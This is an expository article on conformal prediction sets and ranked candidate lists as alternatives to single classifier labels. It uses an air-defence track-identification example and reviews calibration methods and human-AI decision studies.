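# Prediction sets and ranked candidate lists in place of single classifier labels

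## Single labels, ranked lists and prediction sets

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a radar track, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers report only the class that scores highest. They can also report several candidates, either as a ranked list of fixed length or as a prediction set, whose size varies with the input. Conformal prediction, a widely studied way of building prediction sets, uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off score so that the sets contain the true class at a rate the designer has chosen, such as 90% of cases. The choice of display matters most where a person makes the final decision. In military identification, for example, software labels objects in sensor data and an operator decides what to do about them.

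Suppose an air-defence operator is watching one radar track, a sensor system's record of a single detected object over time. A classifier with four classes scores the track as strike aircraft 0.48, airliner 0.30, military transport 0.17 and helicopter 0.05. The table shows four ways to display this result on a screen, alongside the same four for a second, much clearer track. The prediction sets include every class that scores at or above a cut-off of 0.20.

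| Display | Ambiguous track (0.48, 0.30, 0.17, 0.05) | Clear track (0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Top label alone | Strike aircraft | Strike aircraft |
| Top label with score | Strike aircraft, 0.48 | Strike aircraft, 0.97 |
| Ranked top-3 list | Strike aircraft, airliner, military transport | Strike aircraft, airliner, military transport |
| Prediction set | Strike aircraft, airliner | Strike aircraft |

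The top label alone is the quickest to read but gives the operator the least information. The operator cannot see that more than half of the total score went to other classes, or that the second-ranked class is a civilian aircraft. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a Sandia National Laboratories conference paper on automatic target recognition (software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data), argued that image analysts need a reliability estimate with every identification and that the field had mostly neglected the matter.

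Adding the score separates the two tracks, but the operator must still guess how the other 0.52 is divided among the other classes. A guess of "mostly helicopter" would lead to a very different picture from "mostly airliner". Some users also distrust such numbers. *Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher on how US Navy crews judge aircraft, reports that air-defence officers said a numerical threat rating implies more precision than the judgement behind it can support. The same complaint could be made about a class score with two decimals if nobody has checked it against real frequencies.

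A ranked list includes the airliner as a candidate, but the third row of the table shows exactly the same list for both tracks. A top-k list always holds the k highest-scoring classes, however easy or hard the case, so on the clear track it gives the operator two near-impossible alternatives. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) write in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that such lists provide alternatives without quantifying uncertainty. The prediction set does some of both because its length changes, with two names for the doubtful track and one for the clear track. A set with exactly one member is called a singleton.

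The set doesn't show how its members' scores compare. Scores of 0.40 and 0.40 would put the same two names on the screen as 0.75 and 0.21. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this their main contrast with probabilities. The set carries no measure of how credible each item is, so the decision maker has to find some way of choosing. The display also omits military transport, which scored 0.17 and may be the true class. Coverage is the share of cases in which the displayed candidates include the true class, so 90% coverage means the set omits it in one case in ten. That figure is an average over many cases, but Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes misread it as a statement about the individual case on the screen.

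A designer could show scores beside the members of a set, but Cresswell and colleagues withheld both scores and ranking from their participants to isolate the effect of the set itself.

### What a softmax score measures

The four numbers in the example are softmax scores. A neural network first computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

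$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw numbers of 2.26, 1.79, 1.22 and 0 give the ambiguous track its scores of 0.48, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.05.

These scores look like probabilities, and an operator will tend to read them that way. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the stated outcome occurs. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If the scores for this track were calibrated, about 48 of 100 tracks like it would be strike aircraft and 30 would be airliners, and a commander could weigh those odds. But the softmax formula does not guarantee calibration, so Hullman and colleagues call its outputs "pseudoprobabilities".

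Training contributes to this overconfidence. The usual procedure penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the score it gave to the true class. Even after the network ranks the true class first on nearly all its training examples, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the top scores closer to 1. Doubling all the raw numbers for the ambiguous track, for example, would raise the score for strike aircraft from 0.48 to 0.65 without changing the order of the classes or adding any evidence about the aircraft. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older type of network with a 110-layer one on the same image collection. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

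In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident, rather than overconfident, on familiar kinds of images, meaning they are right more often than their scores suggest. Temperature scaling, a simple method that divides all the raw numbers by one constant chosen on labelled examples kept out of training, works well on such images. For one of the newer models, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.094 to 0.016. The method fails when the images change. Under the heaviest image corruptions, every recalibration method they tried on another of the new models left a larger gap than no recalibration.

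The results are worse for overhead imagery. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on 16 image networks, using satellite and aerial scenes with simulated cloud added. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.15 under the thickest cloud, and the models remained overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images, as it would have to be in practice, did not correct this overconfidence. If confidence stays high while accuracy collapses, prediction sets built from the same scores will stay short and will often omit the true label.

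Even after recalibration, a high score can be misleading, because softmax scores depend only on how the listed classes compare with one another. Adding 10 to every raw number, or subtracting 10, leaves all the scores unchanged. A drone is not on the four-class list, but the classifier would still divide a total score of 1 among strike aircraft, airliner, transport and helicopter. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, criticises two common methods of combining evidence for the same reason. They spread belief over a fixed list of hypotheses and so favour the best fit even when nothing on the list fits well. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports experiments with networks trained on five types of target from a standard collection of military radar images. When the networks were shown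 types they had not learned, the highest softmax score did not reliably distinguish the unknown targets from the known ones. Such inputs, which differ in kind from those the classifier was trained and calibrated on, are called out-of-distribution.

### Reliance and overreliance

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the machine's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour that an experimenter can observe, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means following the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

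These definitions are easy to apply to a single label, because the label is right or wrong and the operator accepts it or does not. They are harder to apply to a set. An operator who picks from a set that omits the true class is overrelying on it, and one who goes outside a set that contains the true class is underrelying on it. But the operator can also make a mistake that isn't possible with a single label, which is to pick the wrong member of a set that contains the true class, such as calling the airliner a strike aircraft.

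Researchers therefore often report the adoption rate, the share of answers that people choose from the displayed candidates. An adoption rate that matches the sets' coverage does not guarantee that people relied on the right sets. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 90 of 100 tracks, and an operator picks from the set 90 times. The operator could have chosen from all ten sets that lacked the true label and rejected ten that contained it. Raees and Papangelis similarly object to reporting agreement rates alone, because they do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

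### Three questions that need separate answers

Experiments on these displays can test whether the display contains the correct label, whether the person picks it, and whether person and model together do better than either alone. A good result on one of these guarantees little about the others. Cresswell and colleagues had people sort online comments into ten emotions with the help of prediction sets. The sets contained the correct emotion in 91.8% of test cases, and participants chose it 59.1% of the time. They did clearly better than people who had no help, but the model's top label was correct in 67.2% of cases, so the model alone would have done better on this task.

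Coverage depends on the classifier and its cut-off, and researchers can measure it without human participants. The accuracy of a person choosing from the set also depends on that person's ability. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users at opposite extremes. An "expert verifier" recognises the true class whenever the set includes it, so its accuracy equals the coverage. A "random guesser" picks from the set at random. If every set held two classes and coverage were 90%, the verifier would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. Lengthening every set to three classes might raise coverage to 95%, which would raise the verifier's accuracy to 95% but lower the guesser's to about 32%. Whether longer sets are useful therefore depends on how well the user can tell the candidates apart by other means.

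Many studies have compared human-AI pairs with each partner working alone, though most used displays other than prediction sets. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a gain the paper calls "augmentation". They did not achieve "synergy", which means beating both partners, and fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better. Showing the machine's confidence made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that a label plus a score is enough.

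Whether the pair beat its better member did depend on who was stronger to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the machine managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same design applied to fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the machine 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, again found that pairs did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better partner (by 0.35). It covers generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so it is indirect evidence for a display of aircraft types.

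Where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, comparing how well that person decides with the display and without it, or with a different display, is more useful than testing for synergy.

### What the operator has to decide

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, and what type it is. The four-class example addresses only type, but mistaking a friendly object for a hostile one can be fatal even when the type is correct. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reported on the investigation into how the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18 jets, for which "strike aircraft" would have been a correct label. Rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the error.

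Liebhaber and Feher found that experienced Navy personnel form a hypothesis about an aircraft's type and then test it against cues: the track's origin, its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civil air lane, and radar emissions. When a cue conflicted with the hypothesis, participants tended to explain the conflict or absorb it, and the researchers saw no sign that they switched to a different type of aircraft. If an operator takes that first hypothesis from the screen, the single label "strike aircraft" could be hard to abandon. A set that also lists "airliner" would at least show the alternative from the start. This is an inference, since Liebhaber and Feher did not test sets.

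In the late 1980s, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, while the crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a real threat. According to Farrell, an engagement decision requires an identity at a level of confidence set by the rules of engagement. The prediction set "strike aircraft or airliner" may accurately describe what the radar data support, but the crew must still choose whether to engage, hold fire or use some of the remaining time to check another cue.

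## How conformal prediction builds a set

The cut-off of 0.20 in the four-class example was arbitrary, so there was no way to know how often the resulting sets would contain the true class. Conformal prediction instead calculates the cut-off from labelled examples. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier without retraining it.

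### From labelled examples to a cut-off

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. The designer begins by choosing an error rate α. An α of 0.10 allows the sets to miss the true class in 10% of cases, which corresponds to 90% coverage. The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
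2. Run the classifier on each of them and compute a conformal score: 1 minus the softmax score of the true class. It is near 0 if the true class received a high softmax score and near 1 if it received almost none.
3. Sort the n conformal scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the softmax score for every class on the list, and include each class whose result does not exceed the cut-off.

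Suppose the designer has 19 tracks of confirmed type, and their sorted conformal scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.94. For α = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.85. A class therefore enters the set if its softmax score is at least 0.15. On the ambiguous track, strike aircraft (0.48), airliner (0.30) and military transport (0.17) enter the set, but helicopter (0.05) does not. On the clear track, only strike aircraft enters. The table shows the results of applying other error rates to the same 19 scores.

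| Coverage target | Rank | Cut-off | Softmax score needed | Ambiguous track | Clear track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | None | Any | All four classes | All four classes |
| 95% | 19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Strike aircraft, airliner, military transport | Strike aircraft |
| 90% | 18 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Strike aircraft, airliner, military transport | Strike aircraft |
| 80% | 16 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Strike aircraft | Strike aircraft |
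| 75% | 15 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Empty | Strike aircraft |

At a 99% target, the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the method includes every class, even on the clear track. Sets at a 99% target can be shorter than the full list only with at least 99 calibration cases. A 100% target always produces the full list.

At a 75% target the ambiguous track gets an empty set, because no class reaches 0.53. An empty set counts as a miss, since it cannot contain the true class. It is also hard to interpret, because it can result from confusion among listed classes, as it does here, or from an object of an unlisted type. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applied the same rule to the spectra of astronomical events. At an 80% target, 40% of the spectra from unfamiliar types of event produced an empty set, which the paper treats as a strong sign that the event belongs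 to no known class. But at a 90% target, 77.5% of the unfamiliar spectra produced a set with exactly one class, which was necessarily wrong. A designer who wants a warning about unknown objects would do better to add a separate detector than to rely on empty sets.

### Why the true class gets in at the chosen rate

The proof consists of counting ranks. The new track has a true class, even though the operator does not know it, and that class has a conformal score. Adding this score to the 19 calibration scores makes 20 numbers. If the new track is the same sort of case as the calibration tracks, its score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the largest, or at any rank in between. (This version of the argument assumes that no two scores are equal.) The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. That happens when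 the new score takes one of the ranks from 1 to 18 among the 20, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%. For any n and α that leave the rank no higher than n,

$$P(\text{true class in set}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}$$

Coverage is never below 1 − α and never more than 1/(n+1) above it. The formula uses n+1 because the new case takes up one of the ranks. With 19 scores and a 90% target, taking 90% of 19 and rounding down to the 17th score would give coverage of only 17/20, or 85%.

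The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but quality affects the length of the sets. If the softmax scores were random noise, each class would enter the set with probability 0.9, and sets drawn from the four-class list would hold 3.6 classes on average. They would still contain the true class 90% of the time, but an operator would learn nothing from them.

The argument needs exchangeability because it depends on all 20 ranks being equally likely. *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2024) defines data points as exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source always meet this condition, but a mix of training examples and new cases does not, because training has already raised the softmax scores of the training examples'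 true classes. A cut-off computed from training examples would usually be too low, and the sets would miss the true class too often.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the method as a test of exchangeability. For each candidate label, the procedure in effect adds the new case to the calibration data under that label and checks whether the enlarged dataset still looks exchangeable. The prediction set contains every label that passes.

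Changes in the data between calibration and use can break the guarantee. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. Changing only the proportions of the two classes also broke the guarantee. A military unit might cause a similar change by installing a new radar or moving to a different theatre.

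The sets do not reliably grow when such a change occurs. Bhattacharjee and Jung added noise to satellite images of ten types of land use. With a 95% target, one network's average set grew from 1.2 classes on clean images to 7.7 under the heaviest electronic noise. Another network stayed overconfident, and its average set remained at about one class throughout.

### Adaptive sets and their regularized version

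The plain conformal score uses the softmax score of a single class. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest sets on average, but its coverage tends to be too low on hard groups of cases and too high on easy ones. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS), which use a different score to spread coverage more evenly.

The APS procedure ranks the classes by softmax score and keeps a running total. On the ambiguous track, the total is 0.48 for strike aircraft, 0.78 after adding airliner, 0.95 after military transport and 1.00 after helicopter. The conformal score of a class is the total once that class is added. Calibration works as before, taking the 18th smallest of the true-class scores from the 19 labelled tracks. If this threshold is 0.93, the procedure adds classes to a new track's set in rank order until the total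 reaches 0.93. The ambiguous track needs three classes, and the clear track needs one because its top class has a softmax score of 0.97. The set always includes the top class, so it is never empty.

The method adds classes to the set until their softmax scores reach a total chosen to give 90% coverage on labelled data. This calibration is needed because softmax scores often aren't true probabilities. If they were, the designer could skip it and stop adding classes once the total reached 0.90.

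Some versions of APS decide at random whether to include the last class, which brings coverage closer to the target but makes empty sets possible again. In Bhattacharjee and Jung's tests on clean images with a 90% target, three of the four networks averaged slightly less than one class per set, so some sets were empty. Random inclusion could also be awkward for an operator, since the same radar data could produce a different set each time.

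APS has a more serious problem when there are many classes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. With one accurate network, APS needed an average of 19.7 classes per set to reach 90% coverage. Hundreds of classes had tiny softmax scores, and their order was mostly random. When the true class was among them, the running total had to go far down the list to reach it, which raised the cut-off for every image.

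Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for classes far down the ranking:

$$\text{RAPS score} = \text{running total} + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{rank} - k_{\text{reg}})$$

Here k_reg is the number of top-ranked classes that receive no penalty, and λ is the amount added to a class's score for each rank beyond k_reg. With k_reg = 2 and λ = 0.1, military transport's score on the ambiguous track would rise from 0.95 to 1.05 and helicopter's from 1.00 to 1.20, while the top two scores would not change. The designer applies the same penalty to the calibration cases before taking the cut-off, so the guarantee still holds. On ImageNet, RAPS cut the average set from 19.7 classes to 2.0 with no loss of coverage. Cresswell and colleagues used RAPS to build the sets in their trial.

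A heavy penalty makes the large sets less reliable. The table shows how often sets of different sizes contained the true class for another ImageNet network. Overall coverage is 90% in every column.

| Classes in the set | No penalty (APS) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 to 3 | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 59% |

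With λ = 0.1, only 22 of the 20,000 test images got a set of more than ten classes, so the 59% is a rough figure, but the 71% is based on 1,436 images. A user of that system would find the true class missing most often from long sets, which are already a sign of a difficult case. The light penalty avoids this and still removes most of the longest sets.

### Measuring the coverage of a top-k list

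For a ranked list of fixed length, the designer chooses the length k instead of calibrating a cut-off, then measures coverage as the share of labelled examples whose true class is among the top k. Cresswell and colleagues did this for lists of three, then used the lists' miss rate as α for their conformal sets. This gave the two displays nearly equal coverage, so a difference in people's accuracy could not be due simply to one display containing the right answer more often.

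Because k is a whole number, the designer cannot choose the coverage freely. If the top class were right for 80% of tracks and the top two contained the true class for 92%, no fixed list would give exactly 90%. To reach 90% in their comparison, Angelopoulos and colleagues switched at random between two neighbouring list lengths. For the network in the table above, these lists needed 2.63 classes on average, against 2.11 for RAPS, which is a modest saving. They also proved that RAPS with a heavy penalty never produces a set longer than the shortest fixed list that reaches the target on the calibration data.

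### What the percentage refers to

Coverage is an average over many cases, but even specialists sometimes treat it as the probability that a particular set is correct. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose prediction set at 95% confidence contains diseases B and D, and write that the disease "is either B or D with 95% probability". The guarantee does not support that statement, because the same procedure, at the same coverage level, can produce both an empty set, which cannot contain the true class, and a set of every class, which must contain it.

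A guarantee for each individual case would be more useful, but Tibshirani and colleagues show that a method can provide one for every possible data source only by giving uselessly large sets. Marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases, still limits how much coverage can vary between kinds of cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from standard probability inequalities. The simplest of these, Markov's inequality, implies that if sets miss the correct label 5% of the time overall, at most 10% of cases can be of a kind where they miss it at least half the time, and at most 5% can be of a kind where they always miss it.

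The missed 5% could all belong to one class that matters a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 tracks, of which 950 are military aircraft and 50 are airliners. If the sets contained the true class for every military aircraft but for none of the airliners, coverage would be 950/1,000. The system would meet a 95% target while leaving "airliner" off the screen for every airliner. If the unit then moved to an area where half the tracks were airliners, coverage would drop to 50%.

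Real results are less extreme but go in the same direction. Mehrtens and colleagues tested APS on a collection of skin images covering seven conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

The percentage does not apply to singletons either. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems with two classes and 90% coverage. One gives a correct single label in 80% of cases, both classes in 10% and a wrong single label in 10%, so one singleton in nine is wrong. The other gives both classes in 90% of cases and a wrong single label in 10%, so every singleton is wrong. In their own skin-image tests, singletons contained the true class more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's ability to recognise easy cases, since the conformal method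 does not ensure it.

A prediction set that lists every class can never miss, as *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out, so if users ignore these sets, coverage among the rest is lower than the overall figure whenever there are any misses. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) gives an example with images of vehicles, aircraft and birds. Of 30 prediction sets, 3 missed the true class, which matches a 90% target. Nine of the 30 listed all three classes, so the 3 misses were 14% of the 21 sets that narrowed the choice. A crew that acts only on sets that narrow the choice should therefore ask for the error rate of those sets, which the designer can measure on labelled data.

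### Coverage for each class

Class-conditional coverage, which holds separately within each true class, would rule out the airliner failure. To achieve it, the designer splits the calibration cases by true class and computes a separate cut-off from each group, such as one from the strike aircraft and another from the airliners. The true class of a new track is unknown, so the procedure compares each candidate class with its own cut-off.

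Suppose the classifier often gives real airliners low softmax scores, and the airliner cut-off comes out at 0.97. The set then includes "airliner" whenever its softmax score is at least 0.03. A track with scores of 0.90 for strike aircraft and 0.06 for airliner would produce a set containing only strike aircraft under the common cut-off of 0.85, but separate cut-offs would add airliner. The operator would see more two-class sets, many of them for aircraft that really are military, but the sets would include the correct label for real airliners at a known rate.

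This method needs enough examples of every class. The rank formula now uses the number of calibration cases in one class, so 90% coverage of airliners requires at least 9 labelled airliners, and 95% requires at least 19. With fewer, "airliner" appears in every set, including the one for the clear track. If 5% of recorded tracks are airliners, the designer would need about 380 labelled tracks to expect 19 airliners. Rare military types would require even more tracks. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes that separate calibration often gives rare classes overcautious and uninformative sets, and *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) did not calibrate classes separately because there were too few labelled galaxies.

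*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise. Macro-coverage is the plain average of the classes' coverage rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the airliner example, coverage of 100% for three military classes and 0% for airliners gives a macro-coverage of 75%, which would reveal the failure, unlike the marginal coverage of 95%. But because macro-coverage is still an average, 90% across four classes could mean 100% for each military class and 60% for airliners. If mistaking an airliner for a military aircraft is the error that matters most, a separate coverage requirement for airliners is safer and probably worth the effort of collecting labelled airliners.

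### Small calibration samples

The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases, even 19, but it is an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. A unit in the field uses a system calibrated on just one of those samples. If its 19 tracks happened to be easy ones, the cut-off is too low and the sets will miss the correct label too often until the next calibration.

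Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration produces. For scores without ties it is a Beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\ l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 19 and α = 0.10 this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.90, as the guarantee requires, but about one calibration in five gives coverage below 85%, and one in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that number for most purposes.

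In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) checked this on images of nine tissue types. They calibrated one classifier many times with different small samples and measured coverage after each calibration. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory predicts. But with 10 cases per sample, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the samples reached 200 cases. Kladny and colleagues warn that the usual claim that the guarantee holds for any sample size could encourage inexperienced users to calibrate on too few cases.

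Methods that adapt the sets to each case can make this worse. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) observes that local calibration, which gives most weight to calibration cases resembling the new one, leaves fewer cases to determine each cut-off. The sets then vary considerably from one calibration sample to another, even if the classifier is well trained. Class-conditional calibration has the same weakness. A designer with 1,000 labelled tracks, including 19 airliners, would know the overall coverage quite precisely, but coverage for airliners would be as uncertain as in the 19-track example.

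One partial remedy is to set a higher coverage target than necessary. Using the 19th of the 19 scores instead of the 18th raises the target to 95% and cuts the chance of coverage falling below 85% from about 20% to about 5%. In the running example, the softmax score needed for inclusion drops from 0.15 to 0.06. The ambiguous track keeps the same three classes, but other tracks would get longer sets.

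### Sets that include implausible classes

Coverage measures only whether the set contains the true class, but an operator has to consider every class in the set. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the other classes were reasonable. Four experts each labelled 438 image tiles from cervical smears, choosing from eleven options. The researchers reduced these options to four categories and compared the experts' labels with prediction sets from three networks, using the plain score, APS and RAPS.

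With one network and APS at a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 96% of tiles and held 2.08 categories on average. On average, 28% of the categories in a tile's set were ones none of the four experts had chosen. Across all methods, networks and targets, only about a third of the sets contained exactly the labels the experts had given. Hagos and colleagues warn that seeing the correct class in a set may lead users to assume that the other members are meaningful too.

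The experts' labels are an imperfect standard, since agreement among them was only fair (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A category that none of them chose was therefore not necessarily unreasonable. With the plain score and a 90% target, the three networks reached coverage of only 81%, 85% and 86%. The test tiles came from a separate group of slides, and high-grade lesions made up 9% of them, compared with under 4% of the calibration tiles. This difference may explain some of the shortfall.

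For aircraft, some implausible members of the set would be easy to remove. The example classifier might give helicopter a softmax score of 0.17 for a track moving at 500 knots, a speed no helicopter can reach, and the 0.15 cut-off would admit it. The designer could add a rule that gives helicopter the worst possible conformal score on any track that fast. The guarantee holds for any scoring rule, provided that the designer applies it to the calibration tracks before computing the cut-off and also to new tracks.

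## A trial of conformal sets against fixed lists of three

Calibration controls how often a set contains the true class, but the person using the set still has to pick one member. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) ran an early experiment on how people make this choice, reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. They split 30 people recruited online into two groups of 15 and asked everyone to label the same 18 small photographs from a collection with 100 classes. One group saw the classifier's top label beside each photograph, and the other saw a conformal set with a 90% coverage target.

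The people who saw sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, against 5.9 for those who saw single labels. They also found its advice more useful. But both groups labelled 76% of the photographs correctly. On the easiest third of the photographs, the people with sets were more confident in their answers than the other group, though no more accurate. The extra trust may not be a benefit, because it could make people slower to question the model when it is wrong.

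In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) consider 15 people per group too few to detect a difference in accuracy, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the two displays work equally well. Cresswell and colleagues object to the choice of photographs. Babbar and colleagues deliberately chose 6 of the 18 photographs because the top label was wrong but the set contained the right one. Six errors in 18 roughly matches the classifier's usual error rate of 35%, but in normal use, sets with 90% coverage would contain the right label in only about 25 of every 35 cases where the top label is wrong. The selection favoured the sets, which may partly explain the higher trust.

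In a second experiment, with 60 people and 15 photographs, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary conformal sets with shorter ones. The system that produced the shorter sets gave no advice on some photographs and left those to the person. People with the shorter sets were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for people with the ordinary sets. The researchers had again picked the photographs by hand. For three of them, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels, and 93% of people's answers on those three were wrong labels taken from the set. This result comes from only three photographs, but it suggests that people can rely too much on a display even when it offers several candidates.

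### How the trial worked

Cresswell and colleagues designed a larger trial to avoid these weaknesses. They registered their plan before collecting data, drew the test cases at random and recruited 450 members of the public online. Each person did one task with one display, and there were 50 people for each combination. The three tasks were:

- **Objects:** name a household object photographed from an awkward angle, choosing from 20 classes. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 0.22 seconds.
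- **Emotions:** choose which of ten emotions a comment from the online forum Reddit expresses.
- **Names:** choose the type of a name in a Wikipedia sentence from 20 classes, such as politician, company or body of water.

On each task, one group had no help, one saw the classifier's three highest-scoring classes, and one saw a conformal set built with RAPS, which penalises long sets. Candidates appeared in the order of the task's numbered menu, without scores, so the display did not show which class the classifier had scored highest. Participants could choose any class on the menu, not only the candidates shown.

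One screen showed the participant a 94% probability that the object was a book or an envelope. This wording wrongly presents average coverage as the probability for an individual case. Both kinds of display came with the same percentage, so the wording is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But because the percentage never changed within a task, the number of candidates was the only sign of how hard a case was for the classifier.

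The table shows how the classifiers and both displays performed on the test data.

| Task | Top label correct | Coverage of lists of three | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The researchers had matched the coverage of lists and sets on calibration data. On the test data, the sets had slightly lower coverage than the lists on every task, which if anything put the sets at a disadvantage.

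Participants practised on 20 examples and then did 100 test cases for the object task or 50 for the other tasks. They earned a bonus for correct answers. The screen showed the correct class after every response, so they could learn during the test how much to trust the display, but an air-defence operator would seldom get feedback that quickly.

The researchers departed from their registered plan in two ways. They had intended to use a collection of Twitter posts, but many of them were not in English, so they used the Wikipedia sentences instead. They also compared the groups in pairs rather than running a single analysis of variance on all three. Neither change gives much reason to doubt the results.

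### Accuracy and speed

People given conformal sets were more accurate on every task than people given lists of three. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three over no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
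| Conformal sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal sets over lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On emotions, where sets had their smallest advantage over lists, participants labelled 59.1% of comments correctly with sets and 55.4% with lists. Cresswell and colleagues used one-sided tests for accuracy, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values for sets against lists, but all three would stay below the usual limit of 0.05.

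The results for speed were mixed. On names, people with sets answered clearly faster than both other groups (d = 0.9 in both comparisons). On objects they were also fastest on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On emotions, people with no help were fastest. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading and weighing the candidates can take as much time as the shortlist saves.

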